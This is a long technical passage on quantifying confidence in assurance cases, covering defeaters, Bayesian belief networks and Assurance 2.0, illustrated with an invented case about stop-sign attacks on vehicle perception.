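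This is one company's account of its own work, without a comparison group, and Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes. It is still good evidence that engineers keep doubts to themselves until someone asks the right question. But the programmers already knew about the missing results and had never had a good occasion to mention them. Asking them the same question would not reveal an attack that nobody in the company had imagined.

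*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to evidence that arrives later. Engineers leave a place in the case for each expected item of evidence and write rules for how much confidence each combination of items would give, on a scale of unknown, low, moderate and high. Diemert and colleagues apply this to part of a case for an air traffic control system, where two aircraft might be using the same identification code. One doubt is whether the simulations covered enough operating conditions. Simulation scripts taken from real operations give low confidence in that coverage, and an analysis showing that the scripts cover the known hazardous situations would raise it to high. That analysis is not yet available, so confidence stays low, both in the coverage and in the claims that depend on it.

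Because the scale is ordinal, it avoids the arithmetic that Graydon criticised. The engineers still have to justify every rule, and combining many different levels remains a research problem. A vehicle manufacturer could commit to such rules before launch, for example that a year of clean service records will not count as evidence unless staged attacks have shown that a miss would appear in the records.

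### Defeater Cards

Later reviewers can find a defeater of only a few words hard to understand. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found in *Defeater Cards* that several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, based on 46 papers and their own experience, and turned them into a form. The form covers which part of the case the defeater affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers have responded, including any remaining risk.

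One example, a drone that avoids collisions by combining radar, a camera and position signals from other aircraft, is close to vehicle perception. Its safety argument assumed that having several sensors made detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies the errors they share. The card also says that evasive manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late and broke a 2-second limit, but it does not explain how the two figures are related.

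Gohar and colleagues have published cards for several systems but have not yet tested with users whether the cards improve reviews. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company leaves out or misclassifies serious defeaters and displays the easy ones it has removed. The section on who raised each defeater gives a reviewer some protection against a narrower problem, which is that the list may reflect only what a few people know. This is probably the case if every card about stickers names the same two specialists.

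### Attacks that nobody listed

Suppose the manufacturer removes all six doubts in the invented sticker case. The score is now 6|6, which Goodenough and colleagues would call total confidence. A month later, a researcher publishes a new kind of sticker attack that works on the vehicle. The score becomes 6|7, although the vehicle was just as vulnerable at 6|6.

The score can even favour the less careful company, because it doesn't count the doubts a company overlooks. A manufacturer that thinks of three doubts and removes them all scores better than one that thinks of twenty and removes eighteen, though the first has probably overlooked far more.

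Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody will identify every defeater, and they compare this to hazard analysis, where engineers also work from an incomplete list. The comparison is less reassuring for security, because an adaptive attacker who learns which attacks the manufacturer considered will try something else, whereas a hazard does not become more likely when engineers overlook it.

Engineers can add the defeater "unless there is a kind of attack we have not thought of" to cover gaps in the list. Diemert and colleagues suggest answering this doubt by arguing that experienced people used a systematic method, and they accept that some of it will remain. It may be the largest doubt in the case. In the invented penetration test discussed earlier, the possibility of weaknesses outside the testers' repertoire cut confidence after a pass from 71 to 59 per cent. A Baconian score, however,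 gives that possibility the same weight as an incomplete test log.

### Finding more doubts

Published attacks are an obvious place to look for missing doubts. For each of the 20 methods in the survey by Khan and colleagues, a manufacturer could either add a defeater or record that the threat model excludes the method. This prevents the manufacturer from overlooking attacks that are already public, but it doesn't reveal new ones.

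A second team, working separately, can give a rough idea of how many doubts have been missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing a sample, then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second sample. Suppose one team lists 20 doubts, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The same reasoning gives an estimate of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 doubts in all. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every doubt is equally easy to find. If both have read the same papers, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out attacks that neither team could have imagined.

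Language models are another source of defeaters. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposes using them because engineers can miss relevant defeaters when they use eliminative argumentation. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tried the idea on two systems. The models found defeaters that analysts already knew about and feasible ones they had not foreseen. The unforeseen ones show that the analysts' lists had gaps, but not how many were left, since nobody had a complete list to compare with. Newer models would probably find more.

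Somebody also has to separate the useful suggestions from the weak ones, a task that *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters (2026)* aims to automate. A model does not replace a second team with different knowledge. Gohar and colleagues point out that language models have biases from their training, so a manufacturer that uses the same model to suggest defeaters and to check the list may miss the same attack twice. An attacker can use that model too, so it is sensible for the manufacturer's list to include at least the model's suggestions.

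## Bayesian belief networks: modelling how evidence items depend on each other

A Baconian score does not show when two items of evidence are open to the same doubt, for example because the penetration testers and the developers of a test suite read the same papers. A Bayesian belief network can include this connection in the calculation. It is a graph of uncertain quantities, with probability tables for how each one depends on others.

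### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each node stands for something the assessor is unsure about, such as whether the claim is true or whether the vehicle will pass a test. An arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y, and the table for Y then lists its probabilities separately for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents just has prior probabilities. The arrows may not form a loop. As Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) set out in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, the probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

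P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. For example, if two test results have the claim as their only parent, the assessor assumes that they are conditionally independent given the claim.

A small network with invented numbers extends the earlier example of a clean penetration test. One node represents whether the vehicle resists attack. Another represents whether the papers both teams read cover the kind of attack the vehicle is most likely to be weak against. Each has a prior of 50 per cent. Arrows run from both nodes to the penetration test result and the test suite result.

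| Vehicle | Papers cover the weakness | Probability of passing each test |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | Yes or no | 100% |
| Vulnerable | Yes | 40% |
| Vulnerable | No | 100% |

One pass raises confidence from 50 to 59 per cent, as before. A vulnerable vehicle passes both tests with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.58, so two passes raise confidence to 1 / 1.58, or 63 per cent. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios as if the results were conditionally independent would give 67 per cent.

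The network also updates the probability that the papers cover the weakness. After two passes, this probability falls from 50 to 37 per cent, because two passes are more likely if the papers miss the weakness. If the vehicle fails either test, the probability rises to 100 per cent and confidence in the vehicle falls to zero.

Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1998) describe an early project on Bayesian belief networks in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence*. They believed the project was the first to apply these networks extensively to critical systems. They also considered Dempster-Shafer theory, another method for combining evidence, but rejected it partly because it could not account for dependence between bodies of evidence. Ignoring that dependence could make a safety assessment far too optimistic.

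### Two arguments with doubtful assumptions

Safety engineers often support one claim with two different arguments, called legs, hoping that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculated how much this helps in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. In their example, a leg leaves a doubt of 0.1 about the claim even if its assumptions are true. There is a further 0.1 chance that the assumptions are false, in which case they cautiously treat the claim as false. The total doubt from one leg is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, or 81 per cent confidence.

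With two legs, the result depends on r, the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. If two sound legs count for no more than one, the doubt is at most:

0.1 × (1 − r) + r

If r is 0.01, as it would be if the assumptions were independent, confidence rises to 89.1 per cent. It rises to only 85.5 per cent if r is 0.05, and stays at 81 per cent if r is 0.1, because the assumptions then always fail together. Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely. Engineers who discover that one assumption was false learn that they understand the system less well than they thought, so they should trust the other assumption less.

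### Littlewood and Wright's network

Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a full network for such a case in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure. The other is verification, a logical demonstration that the system matches its specification. The network has these nodes:

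- Z: whether the specification is correct.
- O: whether the oracle is correct. The oracle is whatever judges if the system passed a test.
- S: the system's true probability of failure on demand.
- T: whether the testers saw any failures.
- V: whether verification succeeded.

Arrows run from Z to O, S and V, from S to T and V, and from O to T. Another node, which depends only on T and V, represents whether the assessor accepts the claim.

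If the test oracle is correct, a system with failure probability s passes all n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Littlewood and Wright assume that testers with a faulty oracle never see a failure, and that verification against a faulty specification always succeeds. They call these assumptions conservative because evidence that rests on such an error gets no credit. A faulty specification also makes a high failure probability more likely.

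The expert's beliefs about Z and O go into a table of four probabilities: both correct, only the specification faulty, only the oracle faulty, and both faulty. Most of the published examples use 4,602 tests. If none failed, a simpler model with a perfect oracle would give 99 per cent confidence in the claim.

### How much the second leg adds

In the most favourable example, testing alone and verification alone each leave a doubt of 0.12, and using both reduces it to 0.045. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if the legs failed independently would have given 0.014.

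The improvement also relies on an unusual assumption. The expert in this example gives the specification a 0.35 chance of being faulty and the oracle a 0.5 chance. If the errors were independent, both would be present with probability 0.175, but the expert's table has only 0.10, so one error makes the other less likely. The paper gives the covariance between them as plus 0.075. The printed table, which does reproduce the published doubts, has minus 0.075. Changing only this association in Littlewood and Wright's formula gives:

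| Relation between the two errors | Probability that both are present | Doubt with both legs |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely together (as published) | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Independent | 0.175 | 0.069 |
| More likely together | 0.25 | 0.091 |

A positive association is more plausible, because engineers usually derive the oracle from the specification. In that case, the second leg reduces doubt by about a quarter rather than nearly two-thirds.

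Another of their examples shows an even stronger effect. The specification has a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, and verification never makes a mistake when the specification is correct. If a faulty specification always comes with a correct oracle, the doubt after both legs is 0.00022. If it always comes with a faulty oracle, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as high. The oracle's overall chance of being faulty can be 20 per cent in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the tests still work when the specification is wrong, because verification is then worthless.

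### When good news lowers confidence

In another example, an expert starts with 99.6 per cent confidence in the claim. The system then passes all 17,921 tests, but confidence falls to 66.8 per cent.

This result follows from the numbers in the tables. If the specification is correct, the expert expects the system to fail about 4 times in 10,000. That rate easily satisfies the claim, but it should still have produced about seven failures in 17,921 tests. Seeing none is surprising, and a faulty oracle would explain it, so the probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. The expert believes a faulty oracle usually comes with a faulty specification, so the probability of a faulty specification also rises, from 0.4 per cent to 33 per cent. Confidence in the claim then falls sharply, because the expert believes a system built to a faulty specification would fail on about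 a third of demands.

Successful verification can also lower confidence, in one case from 99.97 to 77.1 per cent. The expert in that case thinks that a system built to a correct specification would rarely pass, while verification against a faulty specification always succeeds, so a pass suggests that the specification is faulty.

Two legs can also each raise confidence separately but raise it less together than one of them does alone. If confidence starts at 80 per cent, verification alone raises it to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 tests without a failure raise it to 99.96 per cent. Both together raise it to only 96.7 per cent. An assessor who already had the test results would therefore become less confident on learning that verification had also succeeded.

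*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler example of good news that lowers confidence. Suppose witnesses at an unbiased police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. In a biased line-up, they pick out the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. The paper also notes that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom every judge found guilty.

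Tests without a failure can't lower confidence in a claim that the system never fails, because a perfect system always passes. The resistant vehicle in the invented network also always passes. The stop-sign claim is different because it allows an alteration to work on up to 1 approach in 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers expect the best alteration to work on 1 approach in 200, and the testers record no miss in 2,000 approaches. The engineers would have expected about ten misses, so somebody should check the recording before relying on the result.

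Littlewood and Wright show what can happen in such a model, without claiming that real experts hold beliefs like these. They found some of the numbers through a computer search for surprising cases. They doubt that an expert would be as certain of the specification as the example with two helpful legs requires, and they accept that their conservative rules may exaggerate the effect. But the results surprised them, even though they had built the model themselves, and they took this as a warning against trusting a network's output without understanding how it arises.

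### Applying the network to perception

Littlewood and Wright wrote about software, so the following application to vehicle perception is an interpretation and not their proposal.

| Node | In the software network | In perception |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Specification | Threat model |
| O | Oracle | Criterion for a successful attack |
| S | Probability of failure on demand | How often the best attack open to real attackers works |
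| T | Test result | Results of penetration tests and test suites |
| V | Verification result | Result of the redundancy analysis |

Suppose the criterion counts an attack as successful only if the vehicle misses the sign completely. An alteration that makes the vehicle report the sign too late to stop would then count as a failed attack. If the penetration testers and the test suite's developers both use this criterion, both will record a pass, and running more tests won't reveal the mistake. In the network, T becomes two nodes, each with an arrow from O.

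The criterion comes from the threat model, so a mistake in the threat model makes a mistake in the criterion more likely. For example, a team that assumes the attacker wants the sign to disappear may never consider delay. This is the positive association between Z and O that weakens a second leg. The redundancy analysis has the same problem if engineers consider only the attacks in the threat model.

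Two parts of the software network need changing. The stop-sign claim specifies the attacker's means, so a threat model that leaves out projectors would make the claim less useful but could not make it false. For an error in Z to matter as it does in Littlewood and Wright's network, S has to refer to what real attackers can do.

The formula (1 − s)ⁿ doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in service. Penetration testers choose their attacks, and an adaptive attacker will choose different ones. The table for T therefore needs the probability that the testers would have found the best attack. The invented network uses 60 per cent for a weakness that the papers cover.

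### Checking the specification before testing

Bloomfield and Rushby use a similar network to decide what engineers should check next. They say that they plucked its numbers "from the air". The specification has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. A correct specification leads to a correct system 99 per cent of the time, and an incorrect one does so half the time. The oracle is probably good if the specification is correct and almost certainly bad if it is not.

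After the system passes its tests, confidence that it is correct is 99.49 per cent, but most of that confidence was there before testing. An incorrect system would pass 33.07 per cent of the time, and a system that fails the tests is still more likely to be correct than incorrect.

Bloomfield and Rushby then add a node for testability, which is how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it is correct. Testability is high for 95 per cent of correct specifications and 20 per cent of incorrect ones. If engineers start testing only when testability is high, confidence after a pass rises to 99.85 per cent, and an incorrect system passes only 13.33 per cent of the time. Checking testability first screens out most incorrect specifications and makes a good oracle more likely.

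One entry in the printed tables does not match these results. It gives an incorrect system a 30 per cent chance of passing when the oracle is bad, but the published results require about 86 per cent. The check is still worthwhile at 30 per cent, because it lowers the chance that an incorrect system passes from 13.7 to 7.6 per cent and raises confidence after a pass from 99.79 to 99.92 per cent. Using 86 per cent instead more than doubles the chance of accepting an incorrect system but changes the final confidence by less than a third of a percentage point, so a reader who looked only at the final confidence would hardly notice the mismatch.

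A similar check for perception would be to ask people who did not write the threat model to derive attacks and a success criterion from it. If they can't, or if their criteria differ, the manufacturer should fix the threat model before paying for tests.

### Networks generated from an argument

An assurance case is already a diagram of claims and evidence, which can be converted into a network. Denney, Pai and Habli built a network from part of a safety argument for an unmanned aircraft in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, and in an early draft they described this step as "potentially automatable". Each node has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The expected confidence in a claim is a weighted average of the confidence in the items that support it.

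Bloomfield and Rushby object that an argument shows which subclaims support which claim, but not how the subclaims depend on each other, which is the information that makes a network useful. In a network copied from their software argument, the specification would have an arrow to the top claim but none to the test oracle, so finding a fault in the specification would not lower confidence in the tests. They believe people have to work out these dependencies for each case. Because this takes effort, they recommend networks only for steps where the dependencies are complex.

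Denney and colleagues list the validity of the independence assumptions and the dependence between argument legs among the open questions in their draft. The weighted average is another weakness. A proof that software meets a wrong specification is worth very little, but if confidence is 0.9 in the proof and 0.1 in the specification (invented numbers), the equally weighted average is 0.5.

Converted networks also need a probability that a claim is true when one of its premises is false. Nešić and colleagues consider such probabilities difficult or impossible to estimate reliably, and they cite Graydon and Michael Holloway's finding that these probabilities can leave confidence high after a crucial premise has failed. The conversion by Nešić and colleagues doesn't need them because it calculates only a lower limit on confidence. The assessor still has to judge how likely the premises are to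 be true together, and a shared error affects that likelihood.

Engineers can also keep the argument as a tree and record what its branches have in common. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) proposed this in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, after a real case in which test equipment was found to be wrongly calibrated. The error cast doubt on results throughout the argument, but the tree could not show this. Their method attaches details to each item of evidence, including who produced it, who approved it, when, and with what equipment.

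They tried the idea on a train control system with 42 items of evidence. Their program detected that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. When the program reduced the confidence in all her approvals, confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68 per cent, because she had approved almost all the verification reports. For perception, useful details would include where the attacks came from, which simulator the team used and how the team defined a successful attack.

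Another approach starts from the causes of failure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds its initial network from a causal analysis and from fault trees, which trace how smaller failures combine into a larger one. Newer methods have not solved the dependence problem either. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a new way to calculate confidence through an argument but leaves the systematic treatment of dependent evidence to future work.

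### Where the table entries come from

The entries can come from data or from expert judgment. Fenton and colleagues, for example, used published fault rates where a company had no records of its own. For perception, road tests of published attacks give some idea of how often an attack works on an unfamiliar car. It is much harder to find data on how often threat models are wrong, or how often a wrong threat model comes with a wrong success criterion, so those entries will usually come from expert judgment.

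Experts rarely have such numbers ready. *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers obtained them from a nuclear safety expert. The network had 28 nodes and covered only the early documents for a safety system. The researchers first asked the expert which factors mattered most and which circumstances would make good outcomes more likely. They used the answers to fill in a table for the important factors and added small adjustments for the others. The expert could then enter imaginary evidence, look at the results and correct the tables. The researchers still called the network a "first, unvalidated version".

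A formula can reduce the work. A node with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 combinations to fill in, but a formula called noisy-OR needs only a strength for each parent and one further number:

confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂) × …

Here x is the confidence in an item of evidence, v is how strongly that item supports the claim, and k is the confidence in the claim without any of the items. Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which engineers are 90 per cent confident in test results that give only 17 per cent support, and 50 per cent confident in a proof that would give full support. With k at zero, confidence in the claim is 58 per cent. Noisy-OR multiplies together the doubt left by each item, so it treats the items as independent unless another node in the network connects them. A related formula, noisy-AND, is for claims that need all their supports.

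In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated that a network using these formulas would need 971 decisions at worst for an argument with about 350 nodes, or about 480 if software supplied sensible defaults. They put the average effort at 14 hours, but they guessed the times behind this figure, allowing five minutes to judge an item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how evidence supports a claim. The real effort is probably greater, because their model is a tree and leaves out the links between branches.

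### Testing the effect of uncertain entries

Since many entries are judgments, an assessor should find out which of them matter. The usual method is to vary one entry at a time over a range that a reasonable expert might defend. This is the result for the invented network with two clean tests:

| Entry | Range | Confidence after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the papers cover the weakness | 30% to 80% | 57% to 75% |
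| Probability that a test overlooks a weakness that the papers cover | 60% to 20% | 60% to 66% |

Over these ranges, the gap in the papers matters about three times as much as the skill of the testers, which is another reason to hire people who know other kinds of attack.

When two errors may occur together, the assessor has to vary how often they coincide while holding the overall chance of each fixed, in addition to changing one entry at a time. In Littlewood and Wright's example, varying only how often the errors coincided changed the doubt from 0.00022 to 0.098. If the decision to release the vehicle would change within the plausible range, the manufacturer should report the whole range instead of a single figure.

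Assessors should also enter hypothetical results into the network before the real ones arrive. If a clean penetration test lowers the calculated confidence, they can ask the expert whether that makes sense. The expert may realise that a probability in the network is wrong, or may explain that a completely clean result would mean the testers had used the wrong success criterion. This conversation is easier before the test, when nobody has a result to defend.

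## Assurance 2.0: a sound argument first, then numbers

A Bayesian belief network produces a probability even if the argument behind it has a gap. For example, a clean test can still raise the probability when nobody has checked that the test vehicle ran the same software as the vehicles on sale. Assurance 2.0, the method in which an unresolved defeater leaves a claim unsupported, guards against this by having assessors first decide whether the argument is sound. They calculate a probability only if it is.

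### The order of assessment

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, had seen assurance cases struggle with autonomous systems and with security, and they proposed stricter rules for the argument. Assessment under these rules has three stages:

1. Engineers and reviewers search for defeaters. They must refute each one, repair the case or the vehicle, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt.
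2. Assessors judge whether the argument is logically sound. The answer is yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, assessors estimate how confident they are in the evidence and combine these estimates into a confidence in the top claim.

In their 2025 report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby put logic before defeaters in one passage and defeaters before logic in another, with the numbers last both times. The order of the first two matters little, because a new defeater can overturn a judgment of soundness at any time.

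*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the definition of soundness from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Software can check validity, because the arguments are simple and the check is mostly whether the pieces fit together, but assessing soundness takes human judgment.

Under this method, each step should be deductive, meaning that the claim above must be true if the claims below it are. Many assurance cases use weaker steps. For example, "the vehicle resists every attack in suite A" may suggest that it resists every attack within the attacker's means, but does not imply it. To make the step deductive, engineers would have to add a sideclaim such as "any vehicle that resists suite A also resists every other attack within the attacker's means". Once they write this down, a reviewer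 will ask what supports it. While the case is unfinished, engineers can also mark a gap in the argument with the sideclaim "something missing here".

This kind of check finds real problems. Bloomfield and Rushby's web page *Assurance 2.0* lists an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case arguing that certain AI models were incapable of scheming against people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing sideclaims and unresolved defeaters. Two of them then took separate branches of the argument, questioned every step and criticised each other's work. A calculation on the original argument could have produced a high number without revealing these problems.

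### Indefeasibility

The standard for accepting an argument is indefeasibility, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if people have considered and answered all credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Engineers can stop once they meet this standard.

A case can be indefeasible without being certain. It can contain known doubts, provided that somebody has examined each one and decided that it would not change the outcome. It fails the standard if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or if nobody has dealt with a known doubt.

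This standard is very demanding for the stop-sign claim. Researchers keep publishing new attacks on sign recognition, so it is credible that somebody will find a printed alteration the manufacturer never considered. That doubt could change the decision to release the vehicle. The manufacturer could narrow the claim to known kinds of alteration, make the vehicle rely less on reading the sign, or argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

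Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to build a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. This team has an easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to security, where an attacker needs one vulnerability and the defender has to protect against all of them.

### Six kinds of block

An Assurance 2.0 argument consists of blocks. Each block contains one step of reasoning, the claim it supports, whatever supports that claim, and usually a sideclaim. Assurance 2.0 originally had five kinds of block, and Bloomfield and Rushby later added the exact defeater. Having so few kinds reduces what they call the "bewilderment of choice" and makes it clearer what an engineer has to show at each step.

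The table sketches an argument for the stop-sign claim, with invented details:

| Block | What it does | Example | Sideclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "Perception resists physical attack" becomes the stop-sign claim | The threat model describes the attackers who matter |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One subclaim covers stickers, one covers posters, and one covers all other printed material | Every alteration belongs to one of these groups, and combinations count as "other" |
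| Calculation | Derives a claim from several values | The vehicle reports the sign 40 metres before the line and needs 33 metres to stop, so it can stop in time | The calculation uses the right speed, road surface and braking force |
| Substitution | Replaces one claim with another | What holds for the test vehicle also holds for the vehicles on sale | They have the same software and sensors |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a measured claim | The report shows that testers found no working alteration in ten days | The test log is complete |
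| Exact defeater | Establishes a claim by refuting its opposite | "The stored map lacks a stop sign on the approved routes" is false | The survey covered every approved route |

If engineers list only stickers and posters, the sideclaim has to be that no other printed alteration exists, which is false. Adding a third subclaim for "all other printed material" makes the list complete by definition, but that subclaim then needs its own evidence. This moves the doubt about unknown attacks from the sideclaim to the third subclaim without reducing it. A reviewer can now see where the doubt is, though, and ask what evidence supports that subclaim.

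Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to keep the theories behind common steps, such as a theory of testing, separate from the argument so that they can be reused. Specialists can review a theory once, and each assurance case then only has to show that the theory applies. For a penetration test, the theory would have to explain why an attack is unlikely to exist if a team fails to find one in ten days.

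### Four classes of residual doubt

Engineers can't eliminate every defeater. Before they accept one as a residual doubt, they have to consider how likely they are to be wrong about it and the worst that could happen if they are. Bloomfield and Rushby use four classes:

- **Significant:** a single doubt poses too much risk. Engineers have to treat it as an ordinary defeater and remove it or reduce its effect.
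- **Minor:** one such doubt is acceptable, but many together might not be. If a program that checks code leaves some warnings for people to judge, ten might be acceptable and a hundred might not.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts is small enough, in number and total severity, to accept.
- **Negligible:** even a large number of such doubts would pose too little risk to matter. Warnings about the style of the code may belong here.

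Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain in the finished case. In the third stage, assessors can ignore these doubts or give each one a probability of having no effect.

For perception, a two-second gap in one test video might be minor, but gaps in half the videos would be significant. The doubt that "there may be an attack we have not thought of" is harder to classify. At worst, such an attack could cause a collision at a junction, and other people could copy it once somebody published it. To call this doubt minor, a manufacturer would need a better reason than its vagueness, such as that the vehicle is a shuttle moving at walking pace.

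### Why add numbers?

Two arguments can both be sound even if one has much stronger evidence. Engineers can use numbers to compare them, find the weak parts of a case and decide where more testing would help most. A company can also use numbers to choose cheaper assurance for functions that pose less risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby give one example of harm from relying on words and one from relying on numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

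The stop-sign claim already contains a probability, the limit of 1 in 100 approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby call such probabilities internal because the argument itself has to support them. The formulas that follow are for external confidence, which is confidence that the whole claim is true.

The simplest case is a block with one subclaim:

confidence in the parent claim = k × confidence in the subclaim × confidence in the sideclaim

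Here k reflects how far the assessor trusts the step itself and is normally 1. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the subclaim has a confidence of 0.8, the sideclaim 0.9 and the step 0.95, so the parent claim has a confidence of 0.684.

### Seven ways to combine the same three numbers

A block with several subclaims needs a formula to combine them. Bloomfield and Rushby call the ways the parent claim could be false "concerns" and picture them as an area. Each subclaim removes part of this area, and confidence in the parent claim is the share that at least one subclaim has removed. The right formula depends on how much the removed parts overlap.

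The next table uses their example of three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. In the table, c is confidence, d is doubt (1 − c) and w is a weight.

| Method | Formula | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), but never below 0 | All subclaims must be true, and the assessor doesn't know how they depend on each other | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | All must be true, and they are independent | 0.612 |
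| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | Each subclaim builds on the ones before it | 0.761 |
| Plain average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | The subclaims cover separate, equally important parts | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | The subclaims cover separate parts of different importance | 0.865 |
| Maximum | the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | One subclaim covers everything that the others cover | 0.9 |
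| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | The subclaims support the parent claim on independent grounds | 0.997 |

The chain uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (The report prints two of the confidences in the wrong order in the weighted average, which would give 0.86.)

The doubt in the parent claim ranges from 45 per cent to 0.3 per cent depending on the formula, a factor of 150, even though the confidence in each of the three subclaims stays the same. No plausible disagreement about the individual confidences would have such a large effect. A manufacturer that reports a combined figure should also report which formula it used and why.

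The three lowest results come from formulas for the probability that every subclaim is true. The other formulas calculate how much of the concern the subclaims together remove. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this second approach differs from the logical stage, where an argument fails if any subclaim is false. They defend the difference by arguing that logic and probability have different purposes. For a claim about attackers, though, readers need to know which of the two quantities a number represents.

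### Diverse evidence

The product of doubts suits arguments with two or more legs, each based on a different kind of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95 per cent confidence, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

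The combined confidence is 99.5 per cent, but the sideclaim that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent enough must also be justified. If confidence in that sideclaim is 90 per cent, multiplying the two figures gives an overall confidence of about 89.5 per cent.

This is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone. The multiplication treats failed independence as no support at all, but if static analysis turned out to repeat what the tests had already shown, the tests would still be there. Giving that outcome 95 per cent instead of zero produces:

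0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.99

The low figure is cautious, but a manufacturer might leave out the second item of evidence to raise its score. Zero would be reasonable if the sideclaim also covered something that both items need, such as having examined the right program. It is better to state independence and conditions like that one in separate sideclaims.

Assuming that items of evidence are independent can make a large difference to the combined confidence. If two items each give 49 per cent confidence, each leaves 51 per cent doubt. Multiplying those doubts, as if the items were independent, gives 26 per cent doubt, or 74 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the true figure could be anywhere from 49 per cent, if the items remove the same concerns, to 98 per cent, if they remove entirely different ones.

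They add that this kind of error can be larger when confidence is low. That is true in percentage points, but it can make the error seem less serious than it is when the evidence is strong. If two items give 95 and 90 per cent confidence, complete overlap would leave the combined confidence at 95 per cent instead of 99.5. The difference is only four and a half points, but the doubt is ten times as large. In the 49 per cent example, complete overlap only doubles the doubt, from 26 to 51 per cent.

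The formula has another weakness, even when the two items are independent. Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent confident in a claim and tosses a coin twice. The tosses are irrelevant to the claim, so confidence stays at 50 per cent after each one. But entering 50 per cent twice into the product of doubts gives 75 per cent, because the formula counts the assessor's starting confidence twice, as if it came from the tosses.

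Bloomfield and Rushby's check on the weight of evidence would reject a coin toss but might not reject a weak test. In the invented network, one clean test gave 59 per cent confidence and two gave 63 per cent. Multiplying the doubts from two separate 59 per cent results would give 83 per cent confidence, well above the 67 per cent that conditional independence would justify. The formula is therefore suitable only if each confidence figure measures how much doubt the evidence itself removed, starting from no confidence at all.

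A different formula, from the 2024 paper, shows more directly what a second item adds. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two items of evidence, then:

P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

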